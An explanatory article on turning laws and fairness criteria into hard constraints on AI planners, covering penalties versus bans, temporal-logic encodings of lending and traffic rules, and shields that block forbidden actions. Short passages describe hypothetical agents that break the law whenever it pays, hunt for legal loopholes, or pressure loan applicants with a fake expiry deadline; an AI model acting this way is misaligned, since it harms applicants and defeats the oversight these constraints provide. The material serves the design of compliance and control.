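# Legal rules and fairness criteria as hard constraints on AI planning

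## What does it mean to make a law a hard constraint on a planner?

A planner is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting what they will lead to. To make a law a hard constraint on a planner, researchers write the law as a condition that every plan must meet, and the system discards any plan that fails the condition before carrying out any part of it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places such work in a field it calls legal alignment, which builds legal rules into the design of the AI system itself. The paper distinguishes this from regulation, which puts duties on the people and firms that make or use AI. Fairness criteria, such as equal approval rates for different groups of loan applicants, are much harder to turn into hard constraints.

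### A lender's agent

Consider a lender that hands its loan applications to an automated agent. The agent can ask for documents, check an applicant's identity, approve or deny the loan, and send notices. (The lender and its rules are illustrative and stand for no particular statute.)

An application is always in some state, which includes which documents have arrived, whether the identity check has succeeded, and how many days the applicant has waited. Actions change the state, and a *world model* predicts how. For example, it might predict that four in five applicants will send their payslips within a week of a request. The *planner* is the part of the system that uses these predictions to compare possible courses of action and choose one. A *trajectory*, called a "trace" or "run" in some papers, is one sequence of states and actions, predicted or executed, from the application to the final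 notice. The agent's *policy* is its complete rule for choosing an action in each situation, including situations that never arise for a given applicant. It is different from the lender's written policy, which is a handbook for staff.

A *predicate* is a statement that is true or false of a state, a trajectory or a policy. For example, "the identity check comes before the approval" is a predicate of a trajectory. Predicates are built from *atoms*, which are basic statements such as "identity checked". The software has to determine from data whether each atom is true.

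### A ban and a price

Suppose the law requires an identity check before any approval. The check takes two days, and some applicants go elsewhere in the meantime. The planner has two plans for an application. Under plan A, the agent checks identity and then approves, for an expected gain of 900 dollars. Under plan B, it approves at once, for an expected gain of 1,400 dollars. The planner's designer could subtract a penalty for the violation from plan B's expected gain, or rule plan B out.

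| | Expected gain | Score with a penalty of 300 | Score with a penalty of 600 | With a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: check, then approve | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 (chosen) |
| Plan B: approve at once | 1,400 | 1,100 | 800 | ruled out |

With a penalty of 300, the planner chooses the illegal plan. A penalty of 600 prevents this, but only for this loan. If the loan and both gains were ten times as large, plan B would be ahead by 5,000 and the planner would choose it again. Let $G(\tau)$ be the gain from a predicted trajectory $\tau$ and $V(\tau)$ the number of violations in it. A planner with a *soft constraint* maximises $G(\tau) - \lambda V(\tau)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each violation. A planner with a *hard constraint* maximises $G(\tau)$ over only those trajectories with $V(\tau) = 0$, so it rejects an illegal plan however large the gain. A hard constraint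 can also leave the planner with no plan at all, so the designer needs a fallback, such as passing the file to an employee.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, ran both versions on a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre cell. One agent paid a fixed price per violation, and another pruned every action that it predicted would break the law. Over 400 runs each, the paying agent reached its goal 95.8% of the time and kept to the ban on the centre cell 44.8% of the time. The pruning agent reached its goal in 66.2% of runs and kept to the ban in 65.5%. (It still failed in a third of its runs largely because it misjudged where the cube was or would end up.)

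Could one simply make the penalty enormous? *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large is large enough in a simplified setting. The agent earns between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ at each step, and each step of delay shrinks the value of a reward by a factor $\gamma$. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. At best it earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever, while a safe course earns at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe course therefore always wins if

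$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed about 1.7 if trouble can take 100 steps to arrive, and about 151 if it can take 500. A finite penalty can therefore have the same effect as a ban if the designer knows the largest possible gain and the longest possible delay, but a lender will rarely know either.

Without such bounds, no finite penalty is sure to be large enough. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that with an infinite penalty, the best policy keeps every trajectory within the limit, as long as some policy can. This is stricter than a limit that only has to hold on average, under which the lender's agent could skip the identity check for one applicant in a hundred and still comply. But very large penalties can make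 training noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents by trial and reward.

When a rule sets a level, there may be no penalty weight that gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example: choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The correct answer uses the whole allowance, with $\sin x = \epsilon$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $x = \pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which exceeds the limit, and $x = 0$ for every $c$ above 1, which uses none of the allowance. They are writing about training neural networks, but a planner's $\lambda$ can fail in the same way. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like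 routine tuning, whereas anyone can check a stated limit and see when somebody loosens it. They accept penalties for real preferences.

A planner can combine hard and soft constraints. In *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*, Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023) treat legal norms as hard constraints and ethical norms as soft ones. In their example, a job recommendation company moves personal data between servers, one of them outside the European Union. The planner proposes its lowest-cost plan, and a legal checker accepts or rejects it under EU data protection law. The planner then proposes the next lowest-cost plan, and continues until it has enough legal plans. An ethical checker chooses only among those, so neither low cost nor ethical merit can make up for failing the legal check.

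### Why check beforehand

Human law mostly acts after someone breaks a rule, when a court orders a fine, damages or prison. An agent that only weighs advantages against disadvantages treats a sanction as one more penalty term, discounted by the chance of escaping detection. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, calls agents "AI henchmen" if they serve their principal loyally and break the law whenever doing so is advantageous. It compares them to the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him.

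Sanctions also work less well on software than on people. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents by default lack the fear of prison, disgrace and litigation that restrains human agents. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) notes that a court cannot make a present-day AI system pay damages, because the system has no property rights. The court can still hold the lender liable. Participants at the workshop disagreed about how well such liability would restrain private firms, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

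Software designers can also inspect a plan before it is carried out. But people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules a force that legislators never intended. *Law-Following AI* favours agents that read and reason about ordinary legal text over agents with a few hard-coded rules, and would let them take some legal risks. Hard constraints therefore suit a clear-cut rule like the identity check better than a duty to act reasonably.

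A planner could also exploit loopholes in the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally" would find novel hacks, some beyond human comprehension, and argues that sanctions will fail in that scenario. Hard constraints may not work any better, because a plan can satisfy every formula and still defeat the law's purpose.

### Model, specification, verifier

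*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for checks of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Their formal definition starts from a policy $\pi$, which maps the history of observations and actions to probabilities for the next action. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next, since the modeller may not know which probabilities are right. The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and model a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result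 falls in a permissible range, ideally one set through public deliberation.

For the lender, $m$ would describe how applicants respond and how often the identity service fails, and $\psi$ could be the probability that the lender approves no one before a successful check. The verifier might prove that this probability is exactly 1, or only that it is at least 0.9999. A hard constraint in the strict sense requires 1. Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees and probabilistic specifications as levels of assurance a designer might choose. Ordinary testing produces no such bound, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank it well below verifiers that produce one.

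The guarantee does not account for differences between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a twenty-step application with a 1% error rate at each step, that lower bound is about 82%. In response to the worry that the world is too complex to model, they argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

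Errors in the atoms cause similar problems. The planner checks a predicted trajectory, which can differ from the executed one that the law applies to. When Waldner and colleagues gave their pruning agent the simulator's true positions instead of its own estimates, compliance rose from 64.7% to 93%.

A proof also does not show that the formula captures the law. For the lender, "identity checked" could mean that a scan of a passport is on file or that somebody compared the photograph with a face, and a proof that the scan is on file is of little use if a court requires the comparison. The guarantee does not cover laws that nobody wrote into the specification. It also does not determine who pays when something goes wrong, and Kolt and colleagues state explicitly that building law into AI systems does not replace liability.

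### What a rule is about

Rules differ in how much one has to examine to tell whether they have been broken. Some concern a single action or state. For example, "Never offer a loan above the legal maximum interest rate" can be checked for each offer separately. The legal checker of Hayashi and colleagues checks each action in a plan this way and passes the plan only if every action is legal.

Other rules apply to a whole trajectory. For example, an agent may have to check identity before approving an application and send a notice within thirty days of every denial. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, can express such a rule. The full history of one application is enough to show whether the agent followed the rule in that case, but the approval alone is not. This makes the rule a trace property, which *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines as a property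 that a system has if each of its traces satisfies it in isolation. A planner can therefore discard a plan that breaks the rule, and a shield, a component that overrides forbidden choices, can intervene during execution.

A third kind of rule applies to a policy together with a population. An example is the rule that approval rates for two groups of applicants may differ by at most five percentage points. A single application has no approval rate. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes common group criteria as differences between two acceptance probabilities. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) explains that one verifies such a criterion by computing probabilities from the decision program and a model of the population. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more. In a town where 60% of each group reaches that score, the gap is zero. In a town where 60% of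 one group and 45% of the other reach it, the same policy produces a gap of 15 points, ten more than the rule allows.

Fairness criteria usually fall at this third level, including those that mention no group rates. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants receive similar treatment. Checking it requires a search over pairs of applicants, as *CertiFair* (2022) notes, because a single decision cannot show a violation. Computer scientists call a property that can be judged only by comparing several trajectories a *hyperproperty*. Some anti-discrimination rules are exceptions. For example, a ban on asking applicants about their religion concerns a single action, so a planner can enforce it like any other ban.

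The scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues can accommodate the third level, because its specification covers a whole policy and a whole world model, and the model can include the population. But neither approving nor denying one applicant breaks the five-point rule by itself, so a planner working on a single application has no illegal plan to discard.

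## How is a legal rule turned into a formula?

Researchers tend to write legal rules about actions and trajectories in temporal logic. They pick the atoms, join them with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and add operators that refer to time.

### Operators for time

Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give the example $G(p \rightarrow (s \; U \; q))$. Here $p$ stands for "a pedestrian is on the road", $s$ for "the car slows down" and $q$ for "the pedestrian is on the sidewalk". Read aloud, the formula is: at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. The common operators are these:

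| Operator | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| $G\,\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds at that step and at every later one |
| $F\,\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds at that step or at some later one |
| $X\,\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ holds at the next step |
| $\varphi \; U \; \psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds at that step or some later one, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that |
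| $O\,\varphi$ | once | $\varphi$ holds at that step or at some earlier one |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. Linear temporal logic, the basic version, deals only with the order of steps. Metric temporal logic adds clock time by attaching an interval to an operator. If step $i$ happens at time $t_i$, then $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ is true at step $i$ when $\varphi$ holds at some step $j \geq i$ with $a \leq t_j - t_i \leq b$.

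### Three rules for the lender

Suppose first that the lender's agent may never use a protected attribute, such as race or religion, as an input to its decision:

$$G\,\neg\,\text{uses protected attribute}$$

A ban on using protected attributes can be written as the formula "at every step, the agent does not use a protected attribute." The formula is short because a single atom, a statement that is either true or false at each step, stands for "the agent uses a protected attribute." To evaluate the atom, the software needs a log of every field that the scoring model reads. If the model reads the applicant's postcode but no protected attribute, the atom is false, even in a city where postcode predicts race quite well.

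The rule that identity comes before approval looks back in time:

$$G(\text{approve} \rightarrow O\,\text{identity checked})$$

The rule that an identity check must succeed before a loan is approved can be written as $G(\text{approve} \rightarrow O\,\text{identity checked})$, where $G$ means "at every step" and $O$ means "once", that is, at this step or earlier. The more obvious translation, $\neg\text{approve} \; U \; \text{identity checked}$ ("no approval until the identity check"), would put the lender in breach if an applicant withdrew before the check, because "until" requires the check to succeed eventually. If the trajectory covers a customer's whole history, a check from six years ago would satisfy the "once" formula, so a law that demands a recent check needs an interval, such as $O_{[0,90]}$ for the last 90 days.

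A deadline needs an interval in any case. Take the rule that a notice must follow every denial within 30 days:

$$G(\text{deny} \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\text{notice})$$

The formula requires that, at every step, if the agent denies the application, it sends a notice within the next 30 days. The atom "deny" has to mean the act of denying, because if it meant "this application has been denied", it would stay true forever and the formula would require another notice every 30 days.

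Real deadlines are more complicated. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. The 30 days run from the denial only if the application was incomplete. Suppose an application is complete on day 0, the agent denies it on day 25, and the notice goes out on day 50. The formula above is satisfied, because 25 days passed between denial and notice, but the lender has missed the legal deadline by 20 days. The formula for completed applications is

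$$G(\text{application becomes complete} \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\text{notice}).$$

A lender doesn't have to include the reasons in a notice of denial. It may instead tell applicants that they can ask for the reasons within 60 days, and must then supply them within 30 days of the request. This adds a choice ("reasons given or right explained") and another deadline to the formula. Both are easy to express in metric temporal logic, but the person writing the formula has to know that the rule includes them.

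### From statute to formula: keeping a safe distance

Researchers on automated driving have done much of the detailed work on encoding law. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues encoded rules for German motorways in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, defined its measurable terms, and combined them into a formula.

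One of the rules comes from section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO). Drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. The section does not specify how much distance is enough, how hard a vehicle must brake for the braking to count as sudden, or which exceptions "generally" allows.

The restatement settles some of this by requiring a car to keep enough distance to avoid a collision even if the vehicles ahead of it in its lane stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time to restore it.

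Each term then needs a definition that a computer can evaluate from positions and speeds. A vehicle is "in front" if its rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. A vehicle is "cutting in" if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the car's lane and is heading towards it. For the safe distance, the team used an equation from mechanics:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_1^2}{2b_1} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_2} + v_1 t_d$$

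Here $v_1$ and $b_1$ are the speed and maximum deceleration of the car behind, $v_2$ and $b_2$ are those of the vehicle in front, and $t_d$ is the reaction time of the car behind. The equation subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front from that of the car behind, then adds the distance the car behind travels during its reaction time.

The team set the braking values at 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, none of which appear in Section 4(1). With both vehicles at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is $45 - 42.9 + 9 \approx 11.1$ metres. A reaction time of one second would nearly triple this legal minimum, to about 32 metres.

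In slightly simplified form, the finished formula is

$$G\big((\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in starts}) \rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big).$$

At every moment, if another vehicle is in front of the car in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the car keeps a safe distance from it.

The team tested its formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, nearly all from drone footage of German motorways. Of these, 62.9% kept the safe distance throughout, 77.9% obeyed the speed rule, and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. A planner bound by the formulas would therefore drive differently from most people. The figures don't establish whether the formulas match the law, because no court ruled on these drivers. The formulas also assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is unrealistically short for a human, and more drivers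 would have failed with a realistic one. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that automated cars can follow the rules strictly without disrupting traffic, because they react faster than human drivers.

Three of the rules scored 100%, including the ban on reversing and U-turns, but the recordings contained no situation that tested them. An "if ... then" formula is true whenever its "if" part never happens, so a high compliance rate may only mean that a rule seldom applied. The same problem affects the stop-sign rule in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff. Its formula has the same form as the lender's identity rule: if a car passes the stop line, it must earlier have stood still in front of the line for three seconds. About 90% of recorded vehicles complied, which the paper calls comparably low because most of them never passed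 a stop sign and so complied automatically. Offenders typically rolled slowly across the line or stopped just after it.

### How much traffic law has been encoded

Nobody has encoded a whole traffic code in this way. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, call the task arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving. Schmid, Schallau and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)*, also find that existing encodings typically cover limited subsets. They attribute this to vague wording, unstated assumptions and missing quantities, and recommend that legislators write future rules with automated checking in mind.

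The most detailed count is in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022). Working with a car manufacturer and a law firm, the team identified just over 160 rules in the StVO that matter for motorway driving, about a quarter of which only define terms. They encoded 111 of the 160 or so rules (69%), but only about 69 of those completely (62%). The other encoded rules depended on terms that the team could define only partly or not at all. There were fewer than 60 such terms among more than 600, and about half of them were vague legal concepts.

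Their treatment of the distance rule shows how to formalise a term that can be only partly defined. The word "generally" allows exceptions, such as for vehicles in a convoy or cars moving off after waiting in traffic, but nobody can list them all. So they wrote two formulas. One detects sure compliance and requires the full distance from every vehicle outside a convoy. The other detects sure violations and applies only to vehicles outside a convoy that are travelling faster than 10 metres per second. If a car outside a convoy follows too closely at 5 metres per second, it satisfies neither formula, so whether it broke the rule remains undecided. The formula for sure compliance is the natural choice for a hard constraint on a planner because it keeps the car out of such doubtful cases. A monitor used to accuse drivers of offences should use the formula for sure violations.

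Even when a formula exists, a vehicle's software may not contain it in recognisable form. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) write in *No More Traffic Tickets* that developers typically leave many traffic rules implicit in scattered fragments of code. Althoff and colleagues want each rule stated explicitly in one central place, where people can find and check it.

### Causes, likelihood and intent

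Some laws are hard to encode even when their wording is clear. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by what a formal language must be able to express. A speed limit restricts a state, so a simple inequality can encode it. A law against a course of conduct needs temporal operators. Other laws prohibit *causing* a state. For example, the UK's financial regulator forbids trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but markets can also become disorderly for other reasons. To apply such a law, a program needs a causal model of what would have happened without the algorithm's actions. Laws against attempts and similar offences concern harm that may never happen, so encoding them also requires probabilities.

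Laws that depend on intent are the hardest to turn into formulas. Ashton cites spoofing, which means placing an order on a market with the intention of cancelling it. Two trading agents could each place a large order and cancel it four seconds later, one because it received new information in the meantime and the other because it never wanted the shares and only hoped to move the price. If the log records only orders and cancellations, the two trajectories are identical, so any formula about them has the same result for both agents, even though only the second is spoofing.

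Ashton knew of no temporal logic that could express intention, but an agent's design may provide some evidence of it. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a state if it desires that state and its action causes it. Many trained agents assign a value to every possible state, which shows something of what they desire. With a planner, an inspector could also rerun the decision with the gain from the price movement removed. If the planner no longer places the order, the order's purpose was probably to move the price. The law also recognises lesser degrees of fault, such as recklessness and negligence, which often depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. These may be easier to test in a planner, since its world model contains explicit predictions. But a planner with a poor world model may fail to predict a harm that any competent person would have foreseen, and an objective legal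 test would still count that harm against it.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices, combines nearly all of these difficulties. Paragraph 1(a), as adopted in 2024, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The outline of a formula is easy to write:

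$$G\,\neg(\text{manipulative technique} \wedge \text{distorted decision} \wedge \text{significant harm likely})$$

None of its atoms can be looked up in the data. Suppose the lender's agent tells an applicant that an offer expires in ten minutes, when it is open all week, and the applicant signs for an expensive loan. The message was deceptive, but whether it distorted the decision depends on what the applicant would have done without it, which no record of the conversation contains. Article 5 gives no figure for significant harm, which may depend on the applicant's income. The words "objective, or the effect" also make intent an alternative to causation.

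Instead, the designer can encode something narrower that is checkable:

$$G(\text{states a deadline} \rightarrow \text{deadline is genuine})$$

A formula can require that, at every step, any deadline the agent tells an applicant about is real. This rules out one kind of deception without assessing harm, so it sometimes forbids more than Article 5 does. It doesn't cover any other manipulative technique, so a planner that satisfies it could still break the law. Other items in Article 5 are closer to ordinary bans. For example, the Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Much of that rule concerns what a system does and where, which a designer can establish before anyone uses the system.

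### Who decides what the law means?

Researchers in law and computing often want an encoding to mirror the structure of its source, with one formula for each provision, a property they call *isomorphism*. A lawyer can then compare the two side by side, and when the legislature amends a section, the maintainer knows which formula to change. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, aim for a high degree of isomorphism in their encoding of parts of the UK Highway Code. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates automatically into the programming language Prolog, so people who cannot read temporal logic can still review them. Given a scenario written in plain sentences, such as "the traffic light is red", the vehicle can query the program to check whether it may enter the junction, and the expected answer is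 no.

Legal provisions and formulas cannot always be matched one to one. Maierhofer and colleagues turned section 4(1) of the StVO into two formulas, one about distance and one about unnecessary braking. Their rule against driving faster than the traffic to the left draws on three provisions and a legal commentary. They list the legal sources next to each formula, so readers can trace it back to the statute even when the two are structured differently.

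A basic objection to encoding a law is that it requires interpreting the law, which programmers have no authority to do. This objection would hold even if the formula mirrored the law perfectly. When a statute is vague, a court decides what it means in a particular case, after hearing both sides. An engineer who sets a reaction time to 0.3 seconds decides in advance for every case, and the people affected may never learn that anyone made a choice. Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, warn that if vagueness is left unchecked, whoever writes the code is highly likely to interpret the law ad hoc. Westhofen and colleagues describe a further risk: a lawyer's reading passes through requirements engineers, designers, programmers and testers, each of whom may understand a term differently.

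How serious the objection is depends partly on why laws are vague. Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so on this view precise rules suit it and little is lost. Guitton and colleagues say that vague wording keeps a law applicable to a broad range of situations. If so, a precise formula will go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. Each explanation seems right for some rules. Better measurements make "enough distance" easier to apply, but they can't determine what counts as significant harm.

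Those who publish their encodings reply that software embodies some interpretation anyway, and that a published one can be corrected. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote each rule in ordinary language so that lawyers could review it, put the full set online and invited lawyers and developers to contribute. For vague terms, Guitton and colleagues propose that several people with different backgrounds independently mark the vague passages, write down how they read them, and then try to agree on one version. If they cannot agree, they document the disagreement, and the system implements every proposed reading. It can then tell the user that another interpretation is possible, or refer the case to a person. The lender, for example, might send an application to an employee whenever two readings of "identity checked" give different answers.

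Having many experts review the reading of a rule is a good answer to the complaint that programmers make legal choices in secret. The review does not give those choices authority, and a court can still reject a reviewed reading. Somebody then has to change the formula, which is much easier if it is in one place with a note of its legal source.

### Language models as translators

Encoding rules by hand requires people who understand both law and logic, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Manas and Paschke (2025), in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, describe *TR2MTL* (2024), a system that uses a language model with step-by-step reasoning to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. This reduces the manual work and makes it easier to keep up with changes in the law. They also list weaknesses of methods based on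 language models, including slow responses and the risk of fabricated output.

Any accuracy score for such a translator depends on what counts as correct. A formula can be grammatical, use the right atoms and still mean something else. Take the sentence "a loan may be approved only if identity has been checked". A careless translator, human or machine, could produce

$$G(\text{identity checked} \rightarrow F\,\text{approve}),$$

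which means that everyone who passes the identity check eventually gets a loan. Two short test trajectories expose the mistake. In one, the agent checks identity and then denies the loan, which is lawful, but the formula rejects it. In the other, the agent approves without any check, which is illegal, but the formula accepts it. A comparison of the wording alone could easily miss this, since the correct and incorrect formulas share both atoms and most of their symbols. Westhofen and colleagues tested 26 of their hand-written rules in this way, with simulated scenarios that satisfied each rule and others that broke it.

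A language model can also interpret the law while the system is running, without turning it into a formula. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a situation and has a language model advise the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This approach handles regional differences better and keeps the law in its original words. But the planner depends on the model's interpretation at that moment, and there is no fixed formula to inspect or test beforehand.

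Test trajectories catch only the mistakes that the tester thinks to look for. If a model wrongly starts the lender's 30 days at the denial, and the tester makes the same mistake, every test will pass. Someone still has to read Regulation B to check when the 30 days start.

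## How does a planner enforce a formula?

A formula separates legal trajectories from illegal ones, but a planner has to choose its next action while the trajectory is still incomplete. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads a trajectory one step at a time and stores only the information needed to apply the rule. Software then runs the automaton alongside the world model, finds the states where the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation, and removes the actions that could lead to them.

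### An automaton for the identity rule

The rule that no approval may come before an identity check, $G(\text{approve} \rightarrow O\,\text{identity checked})$, needs an automaton with three states. It starts in *unchecked*. A successful check moves it to *checked*, while an approval before any successful check moves it to *violated*. Once in either of those states, it stays there. Even if an application has fifty events in its log, the planner only needs to track which of the three states the automaton is in for this rule.

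The planner could remove "approve" whenever the automaton is in *unchecked* if approving were a single step under the agent's control, but the decisive mistake often comes earlier. Suppose the agent approves loans by putting applications in a queue, and at midnight the lender's computer approves everything in the queue. Nobody can take an application out of the queue, and an identity check may finish the same day or take several days. The table combines each stage of an application with the state of the automaton.

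| | Application | Automaton | Actions and where they can lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | unchecked | order check → B; queue → E; deny → G |
| B | Check running | unchecked | wait → B, C or D; queue → F; deny → G |
| C | Check succeeded | checked | queue → H; deny → G |
| D | Check failed | unchecked | order another check → B; queue → E; deny → G |
| E | Queued, no check running | unchecked | wait → X |
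| F | Queued, check running | unchecked | wait → H or X |
| G | Denied | unchecked or checked | file closed |
| H | Approved after a check | checked | file closed |
| X | Approved without a check | violated | file closed |

The software first marks X. It then marks every open application for which each available action could lead to a marked state. In E the agent can only wait for midnight, which leads to X, so the software marks E. It also marks F, because the check might succeed before midnight but the agent can't make sure that it does. On the next pass, A, B, C and D each still have an action that leads only to unmarked states, so the marking stops. The software then removes every action that could lead from an unmarked state to a marked one. It removes "queue" in A, B and D, and removes nothing in C.

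Testing each action against the formula as it happens would not have been enough. Putting an unchecked application in the queue doesn't violate the formula, because the application hasn't been approved yet. The violation occurs when it is approved at midnight, and by then the agent has no decisions left to make.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this procedure to agents that learn by trial and reward. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment may produce any outcome that the model allows, and the agent wins if it never reaches a violation. The unmarked states are the ones from which the agent can always win. A program solves the game in advance and produces a *shield*, which lists the permitted actions for every state. The shield can give the agent this list before it chooses, or it can check the agent's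 choice afterwards and replace a forbidden one. Checking afterwards also works for a finished agent whose policy the lender cannot change, such as one bought from a vendor.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, and once opened it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the next three seconds could add six. Like the ban on queueing unchecked applications, this limit follows from the rules and the model together, though it isn't written in the rules.

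Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never violates the formula, however badly it has learned its task. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that nothing afterwards would be sure to prevent.

Both results assume that the model includes everything that can happen in the real environment. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities. A shield for the identity rule can ignore income and credit scores, which keeps it small. But suppose an employee can add applications to the queue by hand, and the model leaves this out. An unchecked application can then go from A to E without any action by the agent that the shield could block.

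Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends shields to agents that see only part of the state, such as a lender that cannot tell whether a passport is genuine. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) builds shields that tolerate late observations. It also builds shields for group fairness, which need a different construction.

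### Why deadlines matter

An agent can wait in state B forever without breaking the identity rule. This kind of shield prevents forbidden events, and it can enforce a duty to act only if failing to act becomes a violation at a definite moment.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A formula is a *safety* formula if every trajectory that violates it has a *bad prefix*, an opening stretch whose every continuation violates the formula. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not refer to danger. The identity rule is a safety formula because an approval without a check completes a bad prefix. Every safety formula has an automaton that detects exactly its bad prefixes.

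The rule that a notice must eventually follow every denial, $G(\text{deny} \rightarrow F\,\text{notice})$, has no bad prefixes, because the notice could still come no matter how much time has passed since the denial. Computer scientists call a requirement that something eventually happen a *liveness* property. Requiring every plan to include a notice doesn't guarantee that the agent sends one, because planners revise their plans. Each day the agent could plan to send the notice the next day, so every plan would satisfy the formula but the notice would never be sent.

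Adding a deadline, as in $G(\text{deny} \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\text{notice})$, makes the rule a safety formula. The automaton counts the days since the denial and moves to *violated* if day 30 passes without a notice. This also provides the date for any later violation report. Suppose a notice counts when it arrives, and the post takes up to three days. A letter sent on day 28 might arrive on day 31, so the software marks the state "day 28, nothing sent" as unsafe. On day 27 it removes "wait", leaving only "send the notice". If a statute only says "promptly", the designer has to choose a number of days before a shield can enforce it.

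### Pruning, optimisation and legal checkers

A shield covers every state in advance, including many that a given application will never reach. A planner can instead build a tree of possible futures from the current state and cut off the branches that contain a violation, much as Waldner and colleagues' pruning agent did. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version that constructs the shield during the search, which gives statistical guarantees.

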